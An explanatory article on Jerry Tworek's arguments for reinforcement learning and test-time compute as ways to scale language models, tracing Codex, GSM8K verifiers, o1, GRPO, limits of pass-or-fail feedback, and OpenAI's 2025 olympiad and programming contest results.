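# Jerry Tworek on reinforcement learning and test-time compute as a way to scale AI, 2024 to 2026

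## Background: from early experiments to the o1 model (2019 to 2024)

Jerry Tworek is an AI researcher who led the work on o1, the first reasoning model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For years, AI companies had improved their language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. In interviews and posts between 2024 and 2026, Tworek argued that they could now also improve a trained model by having it practise on problems, rewarding it for good results, and giving it more time to work before it replies. By the time he left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded a lab called Core Automation, he had changed his view of how far this approach could go.

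On *Jerry Tworek's Homepage*, Tworek describes himself as a "mathematician at heart" and a former quant trader. According to The Org's career listing, *Jerry Tworek*, he studied at the University of Warsaw, interned at JP Morgan Chase, and later developed investment strategies as a quantitative researcher. He joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had around 30 employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He worked first on robotics, then mostly on teaching language models to write programs. This work included the model behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the programming ability of GPT-4.

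### Basic terms

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, but the model learns to predict whatever a person wrote next, whether or not it was correct.

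In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries things, receives a reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. Before 2024, the familiar version for language models was RL from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's judgments of the model's answers. People can judge whether an explanation of opportunity cost, for example, is clear and helpful, but there is no definitive answer to check it against.

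A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute by checking the model's answer. Nathan Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives the example of a model that has to add up all the prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct ones more likely, and returns to the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the right answer, but it has to get there in at least some of its attempts for training to have anything to reinforce.

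A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Producing each token takes computation, so a model that writes a longer chain of thought spends more computation on the question. Test-time compute is the computation spent when a model answers, through longer reasoning or more attempts, rather than during training. A reasoning model is a language model trained with RL to use a long chain of thought before it answers. A scaling axis is a quantity, such as training compute or thinking time, whose increase improves performance predictably. Pretraining compute was the established scaling axis, and Tworek argues that RL and test-time compute provide additional ones.

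### The ingredients, 2019 to 2021

Most of these pieces appear separately in papers that Tworek co-wrote years before o1. The oldest paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019), did not involve language. It used RL to train a neural network to control a five-fingered robot hand. The network practised only in simulation, because physical practice is slow and expensive. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so the team's software randomly varied the properties of the simulated worlds, widening the range and increasing the difficulty as training went on. A controller that works in all of those worlds has a decent chance of working on the real hand.

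The network also had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that it used this memory to adapt to the particular hand and cube, which is a kind of learning at test time. However, the result was weak evidence that RL can teach reasoning, because existing software, the Kociemba solver, worked out which faces to turn, while the network handled sensing and control.

Codex, two years later, shows the effect of test-time compute much more clearly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) finetuned a GPT model (trained it further) on 159 gigabytes of Python code from the website GitHub. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems they wrote, each with a description of what a function should do and an average of 7.7 tests. A solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests. The largest Codex model, with 12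 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems when it had one try at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 tries and needed only one success. The model was the same in both cases, but it used about a hundred times as much computation to answer in the second.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The paper prints three sample problems on which one attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred attempts make success all but certain on the first two, and lift the third from half a percent to about 39%. If every HumanEval problem had been equally hard, with p at 0.288, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. The actual figure stopped at 70.2% because difficulty varies a lot between problems, and some lay so far beyond the model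 that repetition hardly helped. (For the published scores Chen and colleagues generated 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that a random draw of k samples would contain at least one of them, which is 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Putting an estimated p into the simpler formula gives a biased result.)

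A user who asks for a program wants one program, so somebody or something has to pick it out of the hundred samples. Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice matters using Codex-S, a version of Codex finetuned further on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%, so choosing by the model's own confidence gave about a sixth of the possible gain. The samples usually included a right answer, but without a checker there was no good way to find it. The 77.5% is more an upper limit than a realistic score, because the same tests both picked the sample and graded it, and someone using an autocomplete tool has no such tests.

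When no tests exist to check a model's answers, researchers can train a second model to check them. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) applied this approach to school mathematics. Tworek, a co-author, lists the paper on his homepage as an application of ideas from the work on programming. The team collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. They finetuned a model on written solutions, then had it produce 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They used these labels to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is right. For a new problem, the first model writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one that the verifier scores highest.

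With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain roughly equivalent to a thirtyfold increase in model size. Extrapolating from finetuning alone, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that an 80% score would take a model with 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of their largest. But the small model needed more compute for each question. If compute per token is proportional to model size, writing 100 solutions with the small model and checking them all with a verifier of the same size takes about seven times as much compute as writing one solution with the large model.

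The paper has a section headed "Test Time Compute", three years before o1 made the phrase common. It reports that performance rose with the number of attempts up to 400 and then fell. The more solutions the system searched, the more likely it was to find a wrong one that the verifier rated highly. A learned verifier is weaker than a real test in this respect. The verifier's training labels were also flawed, since some solutions reach the correct number through faulty reasoning. Another small experiment in the paper is relevant to chain of thought. When the team trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, without written steps, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

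Neither of the 2021 projects used RL to improve the model that writes the answers. Codex learned by imitating code, and the mathematics project used information about which answers were correct only to train the verifier. The step to o1 was using RL to train the answer-writing model on whether its answers were correct.

### The o1 model

The research went under the names Q-Star and Strawberry before OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's list of contributors puts Tworek under research leadership with the note "overall". The list also includes several of his earlier co-authors. Ilge Akkaya, who worked on the robot hand, and Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, who worked on the verifiers paper, are among the foundational contributors. Mark Chen, first author on the Codex paper, is among the leaders.

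OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the result. Its central evidence is a pair of charts showing the model's accuracy on AIME, a competition for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. The model gave a single answer to each problem. Accuracy rises with the computation spent on RL training in one chart and with the computation spent on thinking at test time in the other, and the points in each chart lie close to a straight line.

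The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so every step to the right multiplies the computation instead of adding to it. A straight line on such a chart means

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but a version published in 2025 has relative ones, and each chart covers a factor of about 100. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the slopes off them. Multiplying thinking time by 100 took accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each factor of ten. Multiplying RL training by 100 took it from about 33% to 66%, a little over half as much per factor of ten.

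Such a line makes progress predictable, which is what makes something a scaling axis. A lab can work out in advance roughly how much accuracy ten times the computation will add. But each equal gain also takes ten times as much computation as the one before. On the thinking-time slope, if one minute of work gave 50% accuracy, reaching 80% would take ten minutes. For RL training, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much computation. A company pays for training once, but it pays for thinking time with every answer. The line cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot pass 100%, and Ord takes the straight stretch to be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

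The charts concern longer thinking. OpenAI also reported what happens with more attempts, and here the methods of 2021 come back. In a majority vote the model answers 64 times and the most common answer wins. In reranking, a learned scoring function picks the best of 1,000 answers, the job that the verifier did for GSM8K. These are the AIME scores for o1, for o1-preview and for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model:

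| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Reranking of 1,000 | not reported | not reported | 93% |

(The body of the post gives GPT-4o 12%, between the two figures in its appendix.)

Taking a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by about four points, while replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised the score by 65 points with a single sample. Repeated sampling alone therefore explains little of the jump. It is harder to separate the effects of better reasoning and longer reasoning, because RL training also makes a long chain of thought useful. Ord compared two models from the rival company Anthropic, a base model and a reasoning model that was probably built on it. The reasoning model was only somewhat better at equal length, and most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times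 as long.

OpenAI's o1 was tested on harder programming problems than Codex had been in 2021, but like Codex it could often produce the right program, and the difficulty lay in recognising it. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 solutions per problem. The system wrote many candidates and chose which to submit using the public tests, tests the model had written, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, against an average of 156 for submissions picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

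From the start, results were less consistent outside such problems. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. ARC Prize tested the new models on its ARC-AGI benchmark at launch, and they earned only modest scores.

Tworek told The Verge, in a comment carried by Digital Trends, that o1 came out of "a completely new optimization algorithm" and a dataset made for it. OpenAI's post describes neither in any detail. Lambert sees less novelty in the principle, because rewarding a model for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of RL. He thinks the innovation lay in applying it to language models without damaging their other abilities. PC Gamer's *Look out, OpenAI's latest chatbot hallucinates less* quotes the same Verge interview on hallucinations, the false statements that language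 models make with confidence. Tworek said the new model produced fewer of them, but added, "We can't say we solved hallucinations".

Tworek's colleagues gave much of the longer public explanation of o1 that autumn. Noam Brown, Akkaya and Hunter Lightman discussed it on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, and other members of the team gave OpenAI's public talk in October. Tworek's own view of the method in 2024 is known mainly from later recollection. The show notes to *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), an interview with him on The MAD Podcast, call o1 "a tech demo good at puzzles", which sounds modest. But in 2026 Tworek recalled that he had once expected scaling up RL to be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

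## 2025: why pretraining and reinforcement learning need each other

Tworek explained his view of the method at length in October 2025, when he was a vice president of research at OpenAI, in an interview with Matt Turck on The MAD Podcast. By then OpenAI had followed o1 with o3 and GPT-5, and he described the three as one line of development. The first, o1, was a demonstration that was good at puzzles. The show notes call o3 "the tool-use shift", where a tool is software that the model can operate while it works on an answer, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. In *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, a written account of the interview, Kowalski reports that o3 was the first reasoning model Tworek fully trusted. It could combine information from several sources, and it kept searching for an answer.

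Tworek considered GPT-5 a smaller step, roughly an "o3.1". That label fits only the reasoning side of the release. GPT-5 is a family of models, and OpenAI's system card lists o3 as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking but GPT-4o as the predecessor of the fast model, gpt-5-main.

### Thinking time

In Kowalski's account, Tworek describes reasoning as the process of reaching an answer one does not yet know, which may involve calculating, looking things up or learning something on the way. Reasoning for longer usually gives a better result. But on the o1 curves each further gain takes much more time, and OpenAI found that most users dislike waiting. The company therefore offers settings with more and less reasoning, and experiments with rules of thumb for automatically balancing quality against waiting time.

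Tworek said that in internal tests models could work on their own for half an hour, an hour or longer. He saw product design as the obstacle, because few people want to sit in front of a chat window for an hour. He expected agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, to make better use of this longer thinking time. Even then, extra time helps little when a question depends on a fact that the model did not learn in training and cannot look up.

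### The case for combining the two

Tworek's central claim is that RL and pretraining need each other to succeed. The evidence for each half of this claim is different.

To argue that pretraining also needs RL, Tworek told a story about GPT-4. When its pretraining finished, people inside OpenAI were disappointed because its longer answers lost coherence. RLHF fixed the problem. This makes sense, because pretraining alone does not favour good answers over bad ones. But RLHF uses rewards based on human judgment, so the story does not show that pretraining needs the kind of RL that produced o1.

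Tworek applied the same thinking to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values, which he regards as essentially an RL problem. To choose well, a model has to understand its actions and their consequences, and the work never ends because human civilisation keeps changing. His view fits the way companies already use RLHF to shape models' behaviour, but it leaves open what the reward should be. RL reinforces whatever the reward measures, and no program can check an answer against human values the way it can check a sum. Learned verifiers could be fooled even on school mathematics.

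The other half of the claim, that RL needs pretraining, comes partly from the history of games. Tworek was drawn into the field by DQN, a system from the AI lab DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games by RL. In January 2026, after leaving OpenAI, he returned to the comparison with games in two interviews. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of one of them, describes pretraining as building a model of the world out of language and RL as adding particular skills. According to the same site's summary of his Core Memory interview, he said that the earlier systems for Go and the video game Dota 2 had no such knowledge to build on, so training from scratch gave them something closer to reflexes.

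These systems were extremely good at their own games, so the weakness Tworek has in mind must be their narrowness. Ord gives examples in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). DeepMind hoped that its Atari system would apply what it learned in one game to the next, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning another. Its Go system was superhuman at Go but could not have played tic-tac-toe. Pretraining on text, by contrast, covers every subject people have written about.

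Tworek told Turck that pretraining and RL are both essential, and he rejected the view that pure RL is the only path to AGI. He expected future systems to add further components and did not say that the two methods together would be enough.

### Why RL is harder to scale, and what GRPO changed

Tworek said that scaling up RL involves more bottlenecks and more ways to fail than scaling up pretraining. He compared pretraining to making steel and RL to making semiconductors.

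Part of the reason is that pretraining uses a fixed body of text, while in RL the model has to generate its own training material, writing a whole chain of thought for every attempt. A faulty checker, or problems that are much too hard, can spoil the whole process. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, stressed that generating these attempts takes much of the computation. It also reported that labs generally still spent little on RL compared with pretraining.

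Tworek gave credit here to a competitor. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train its model R1, released in January 2025, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes as "a surprisingly fast o1 replication". With a verifiable reward, GRPO works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
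2. A program scores them. Suppose two are correct and get 1, and six are wrong and get 0.
3. The average score is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. This difference is the answer's advantage. (DeepSeek's formula also divides it by the standard deviation of the eight scores.)
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

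The older algorithm PPO uses a second neural network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so there is one less network to train. Tworek thinks that by publishing the method, DeepSeek allowed American labs without advanced RL programmes to start training reasoning models sooner. The notes to Latent Space's *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, an interview with Josh McGrath of OpenAI, treat the algorithm as less important. They describe RLHF and RL with verifiable rewards as one family of methods, and identify better data and more trustworthy reward signals as the real innovation.

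If all eight answers are wrong, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. It also learns nothing if all eight are right, because every advantage is again 0.

### How much a model can learn from pass or fail

A short calculation shows how strongly this limits RL. It is an illustration and not Tworek's own. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and the only feedback is whether it passed. The most information that one attempt can yield, on average, is the entropy of the outcome:

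H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Entropy measures how uncertain the result is beforehand. If the model almost always fails, one more failure is hardly news.

| Success rate | Maximum information per attempt | Chance that eight attempts all get the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bit | 99.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bit | 92.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bit | 43.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 0.8% |
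| 99 in 100 | 0.081 bit | 92.3% |

When a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 88 attempts to get as much information as one attempt at even odds. With eight attempts per question, more than 99% of questions are wasted. If better pretraining raises the success rate to one in ten, each attempt becomes about 40 times as informative. A model can therefore learn very little from RL until pretraining has made success reasonably common.

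The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this formula in an essay to compare RL with pretraining. Pretraining shows the model the right token every time, which provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If p is one in 1,000, that is about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much as RL could extract from a one-token guess. Asked to complete "The sky is", a model in pretraining learns that the next word was "blue", while a model in RL learns that "halcyon" was wrong, then that "serendipity" was wrong, and so on through a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

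RL does better than pretraining per sample when the success rate p is above one half, but Patel thinks this is a smaller advantage than it appears. Under the usual scaling laws, he argues, going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much computation as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Most of training therefore happens at low success rates, where the model learns almost nothing from RL and the rare successes make training erratic. He concludes that a lab should give the model harder problems as it improves, to keep the success rate in the useful range. He also thinks self-play worked well in games for this reason, since a player matched against a near equal wins about half the time.

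Ord also considers how much computation each attempt takes. He estimates that in pretraining a model can gain at most 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits per token for most of the process. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail grade, so it gains less than 0.0001 bit per token. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. For the long software tasks on which labs want to train agents, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt. At that length, a model would gain something like a millionth as much information per unit of computation from RL as from pretraining.

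Ord points out that these figures are upper limits. A model may not absorb everything that pretraining offers, and much of what it does absorb is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Partial credit can also yield more than one bit per attempt. Patel similarly concedes that text on the internet may contain instructions for a task but rarely records how to notice and correct one's own mistakes along the way, which RL can teach directly.

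Both arguments explain why RL has to come after pretraining, so I don't think either refutes Tworek. They count more against the idea that RL is a scaling axis on a par with pretraining. If labs move on to longer tasks, each bit of feedback will take more compute.

One way around the problem is to give up the single reward at the end. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, in *RLP*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, put RL inside pretraining. The model writes a short chain of thought before it predicts the next token in ordinary text. Its reward is

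r = log p(next token | context and thought) − log p(next token | context),

which is positive if the thought made the actual next token easier to predict. This needs no checker and gives a reward at every position in the text. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average benchmark score came out 17% higher than after ordinary further pretraining with the same computation. When both models then went through the same finetuning and RL, an advantage of 7 to 8% remained. The boundary between pretraining and RL may therefore be more a habit than a necessity, although the model in this experiment had already gone through ordinary pretraining.

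### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

The information argument also suggests that RL might teach a model nothing new, if it can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, a measure from the Codex paper that gives the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For mathematics, they compared base models (models after pretraining only) of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after RL training.

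The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. Another RL-trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but still lost the lead. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model find its correct solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. This pattern is usually called sharpening.

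With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model solved 25 of these problems and produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24, so its successes were mostly not lucky guesses. The RL-trained model also solved 25, with at least one sound chain of thought for 23.

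As with Codex in 2021, solving a problem once in 128 attempts is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right, so getting it right on the first attempt is a large practical improvement. But "RL builds skills on top of pretraining" sounds like a claim that RL adds new skills, and on this evidence the RL of early 2025 mostly made existing skills reliable.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale RL, better exploration and tasks with several rounds of interaction might go further. Longer training alone may not help, because in their runs the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell as training went on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for RL with a curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, an approach Patel also favours.

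*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how early in pretraining RL starts to work. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical texts, and saved copies along the way. They compared three ways of training each copy further: RL alone (using GRPO), finetuning on written solutions, and the standard order of finetuning followed by GRPO. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone raised the score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched the standard order with one attempt per problem, although the model had never trained on the written solutions.

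They also found sharpening in the standard order, where RL after finetuning improved the score with one attempt but slightly lowered it with 32. Direct RL improved both scores, which they call expansion. Their explanation is that finetuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving little for RL to discover.

This answers Yue and colleagues only in part. In their mathematics experiments, they also applied RL directly to base models, so finetuning between pretraining and RL cannot explain their result. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, whereas some base models in the earlier study needed more than that to overtake their RL-trained versions. A barely pretrained model also has far more room for improvement than a finished one. I think both findings can be true, since RL can expand the range of problems a barely pretrained model can solve while mainly making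 a finished model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

The early results were also fragile. The first version of *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (February 2026) explains that between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some training runs failed to improve at all, depending only on the random seed. The published scores for these early copies are the best of four runs. In one comparison, a good run and a bad run had almost identical rewards during training and differed only on problems outside the training set. Someone watching the reward would not have noticed the problem, which gives some idea of why Tworek finds RL delicate.

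The harder MATH benchmark, made up of competition problems, gives the clearest support for his main argument. Direct RL added 5 to 10 percentage points on this benchmark but never caught up with finetuning. Bansal and colleagues then tried two changes to the pretraining. A model with four times as many parameters started from a higher score but gained no more from RL. A model of the original size, pretrained on 10 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text, gained much more and matched finetuning on one solution per problem.

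The same experiments give weaker support to the claim that pretraining needs RL. When Bansal and colleagues finetuned a model without RL on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, it beat direct RL on GSM8K with both 8 and 32 attempts. But few subjects have that many good solutions for every problem, and finetuning lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while RL barely changed them.

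## 2025: claims that the method reaches beyond mathematics and code

Most published evidence on RL for language models in 2025 came from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Tworek argued that the method worked beyond those fields. He cited as evidence OpenAI's results that year at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, and at the ICPC World Finals in September.

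People who call such results "general" may mean quite different things:

- The method is general. The same training procedure works in many fields, as long as someone supplies problems and rewards for each.
- The model is general. One model does many tasks well, possibly because its makers trained it on all of them.
- Skill transfers. Practice in one field makes the model better in another that it never practised.

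A general method can produce a system that is skilled in only one field. Jiang (2025) made this point about the olympiad on a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and gave the Go program AlphaGo Zero as the example. A lab would benefit most from skills that transfer between fields, because without transfer it has to build problems and rewards for every new field.

### The mathematics olympiad

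The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best high-school mathematicians six problems over two days. An experimental OpenAI model solved the first five and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, used no tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists hired by OpenAI graded each proof and had to agree.

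Tworek wrote on X that the result excited him because "we did very little IMO-specific work, we just keep training general models". He added that the team had used no evaluation harness, meaning software built around a model to manage its attempts at a test. In another post, paraphrased by The Decoder, he said that three of OpenAI's announcements that week came from the same RL system: the olympiad result, second place at AtCoder, and ChatGPT agent (a product that carries out tasks for users). But ChatGPT agent ran on an earlier version of the system with an older base model. The post therefore supports the claim that the training method is general, but it does not show that one model did all three things.

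The model had done "very little" to prepare for the olympiad in particular, but it had trained on plenty of mathematics. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, who led the work, describes a core team of three and a final push of about two months aimed at that year's olympiad. Sheryl Hsu, also on the team, says that nothing in the system was built specifically for the contest. Noam Brown, the third member, wrote on X that the team had spent part of the preceding months collecting good mathematical data and training on it.

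Tworek also said that the result had needed a new research breakthrough, which Wei's team delivered. So OpenAI did not reach the result just by running the o1 recipe with more computation, though more computation did play a part. Brown said that o1 thought for seconds and this model for hours, and that the team also ran work in parallel.

The breakthrough seems to have been in how the model was rewarded. A program can instantly check an answer in the AIME competition, which is a whole number from 0 to 999. A proof runs to pages and can be invalid even if its conclusion is correct. Software can check a proof written in Lean, but the team chose ordinary language because, according to Wei, informal reasoning applies to far more of the world than formal reasoning does. He says progress on such hard-to-verify tasks first made the team optimistic. OpenAI has not explained how it rewarded the model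 for these tasks.

The best reason to think that the olympiad result matters outside mathematics is that the reward was less convenient, even though the subject was familiar. Scientific American (2025) describes the team's goal as a model that can evaluate ambiguity and nuance. Olympiad proofs are a fairly easy test of that, since trained mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is valid.

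The problems were also easier than the medal suggests. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. On the easiest IMO problem, where a human needs one geometric observation, OpenAI's and Google's experimental models both wrote paragraphs of algebra to reach the same point.

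Epoch AI was impressed by the models' reliability. With one submission per problem, they produced five proofs without a logical gap. Publicly available models had done much worse on the same problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, although it could solve the hardest of the five when given several tries. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reliably solving problems that models could already solve occasionally, which resembles the sharpening that Yue and colleagues found on easier mathematics. Epoch AI's analysis concerns how much mathematical ability had improved. It does not test other fields, although it is sometimes read as evidence against transfer to them.

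### The programming contests

AtCoder's finals have a heuristic division, in which competitors spend hours improving their score on an optimisation problem, and an algorithmic division, in which they look for exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI's model worked for ten hours without help and lost only to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. OpenAI sponsored the event. Competitors could always look for a better solution, but a program could score each attempt, so the task was well suited to RL despite being open-ended.

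OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithmic division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Even within competitive programming, doing well at one kind of task did not guarantee doing well at a related one. Within a year, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithmic problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It failed repeatedly on one of the two hardest problems before solving it after about three hours. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness to increase test-time compute.

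OpenAI's results at the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, are better evidence that one model can do many things. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison (2025), said that the company entered a group of general-purpose reasoning models and trained none of them specifically for the contest. GPT-5, which the public was already using for search, writing and other tasks, solved eleven of the twelve problems, each on the first submission. An experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The best human team solved eleven.

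OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a specialised system called o1-ioi, relied on hand-designed strategies and narrowly missed a bronze medal. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Tworek co-wrote, found that the general-purpose o3 did better than o1-ioi without using those strategies. At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system ranked sixth in a field with 330 human contestants.

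These results are a strong argument against building a separate system for each programming contest, but they are much weaker evidence about transfer. A model with no ICPC-specific training may still have trained on thousands of similar problems, and OpenAI does not publish its training data. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* (2026) that the company optimised early reasoning models, including o3, mainly for tasks such as mathematics problems and coding competitions.

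### The exchange with Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, objected in July that people were assuming the olympiad model was general without having seen direct evidence. When Tworek announced that a "much better version" would come out in the following months, Marcus asked whether it would replace the GPT-5 series or was a specialist model for certain tasks.

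According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, Tworek replied that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model. That is a fair description of o1, o3 and GPT-5, but it is hard to reconcile with Codex, a programming model. He also conceded that the new model would "obviously not fix all the limitations of today llms - just some".

Tworek's reply was about the kind of product OpenAI would sell. A company can make a broad product by training one model on many separate skills, so Marcus could accept all of it and still doubt that learning to write proofs had improved the model at anything else.

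### Where a reward can come from

Tworek's criterion is that RL can extend to any subject where someone can judge an outcome and turn that judgment into a reward. He discussed RL beyond mathematics and coding on The MAD Podcast in October 2025. Stellar Moments summarises the examples he gave in January 2026 of where RL gets difficult.

One example is writing a good book, where the author may wait years for the market's response. Another is starting a company, where it can take five to ten years to find out whether the early decisions were good, and even then they may just have been lucky.

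Luck is a bigger obstacle here than the delay. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a certain early decision raises a company's chance of success from 10% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would have to compare two groups of companies, each of size

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800.

A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in one training run, but nobody can found 7,600 companies and wait a decade for the results. An RL algorithm reinforces whatever the successful attempts happened to have in common, so it faces the same noise even though it doesn't run significance tests.

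Tworek's third example is an expert surgeon who succeeds by departing from established practice and doing something nobody has done before. The outcome may be clear fairly soon, but a grader who goes by the textbook would mark the decision as wrong. Only the patient's recovery can show it was right, and a model cannot learn by trying unusual operations on patients. Tworek thinks models could eventually make such discoveries if they had enough time and opportunity to try things. He was unsure how long that would take with current architectures.

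Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, draws nearly the same boundary. The Decoder quotes his view that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to automate by training. For everything else, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that the network generalizes. The Decoder counts the olympiad among verifiable tasks, whereas Wei calls its proofs hard to verify. Both descriptions make sense if verifiability is a matter of degree. No program can look up whether a proof in English is valid, but an expert can tell within hours, and other experts will agree.

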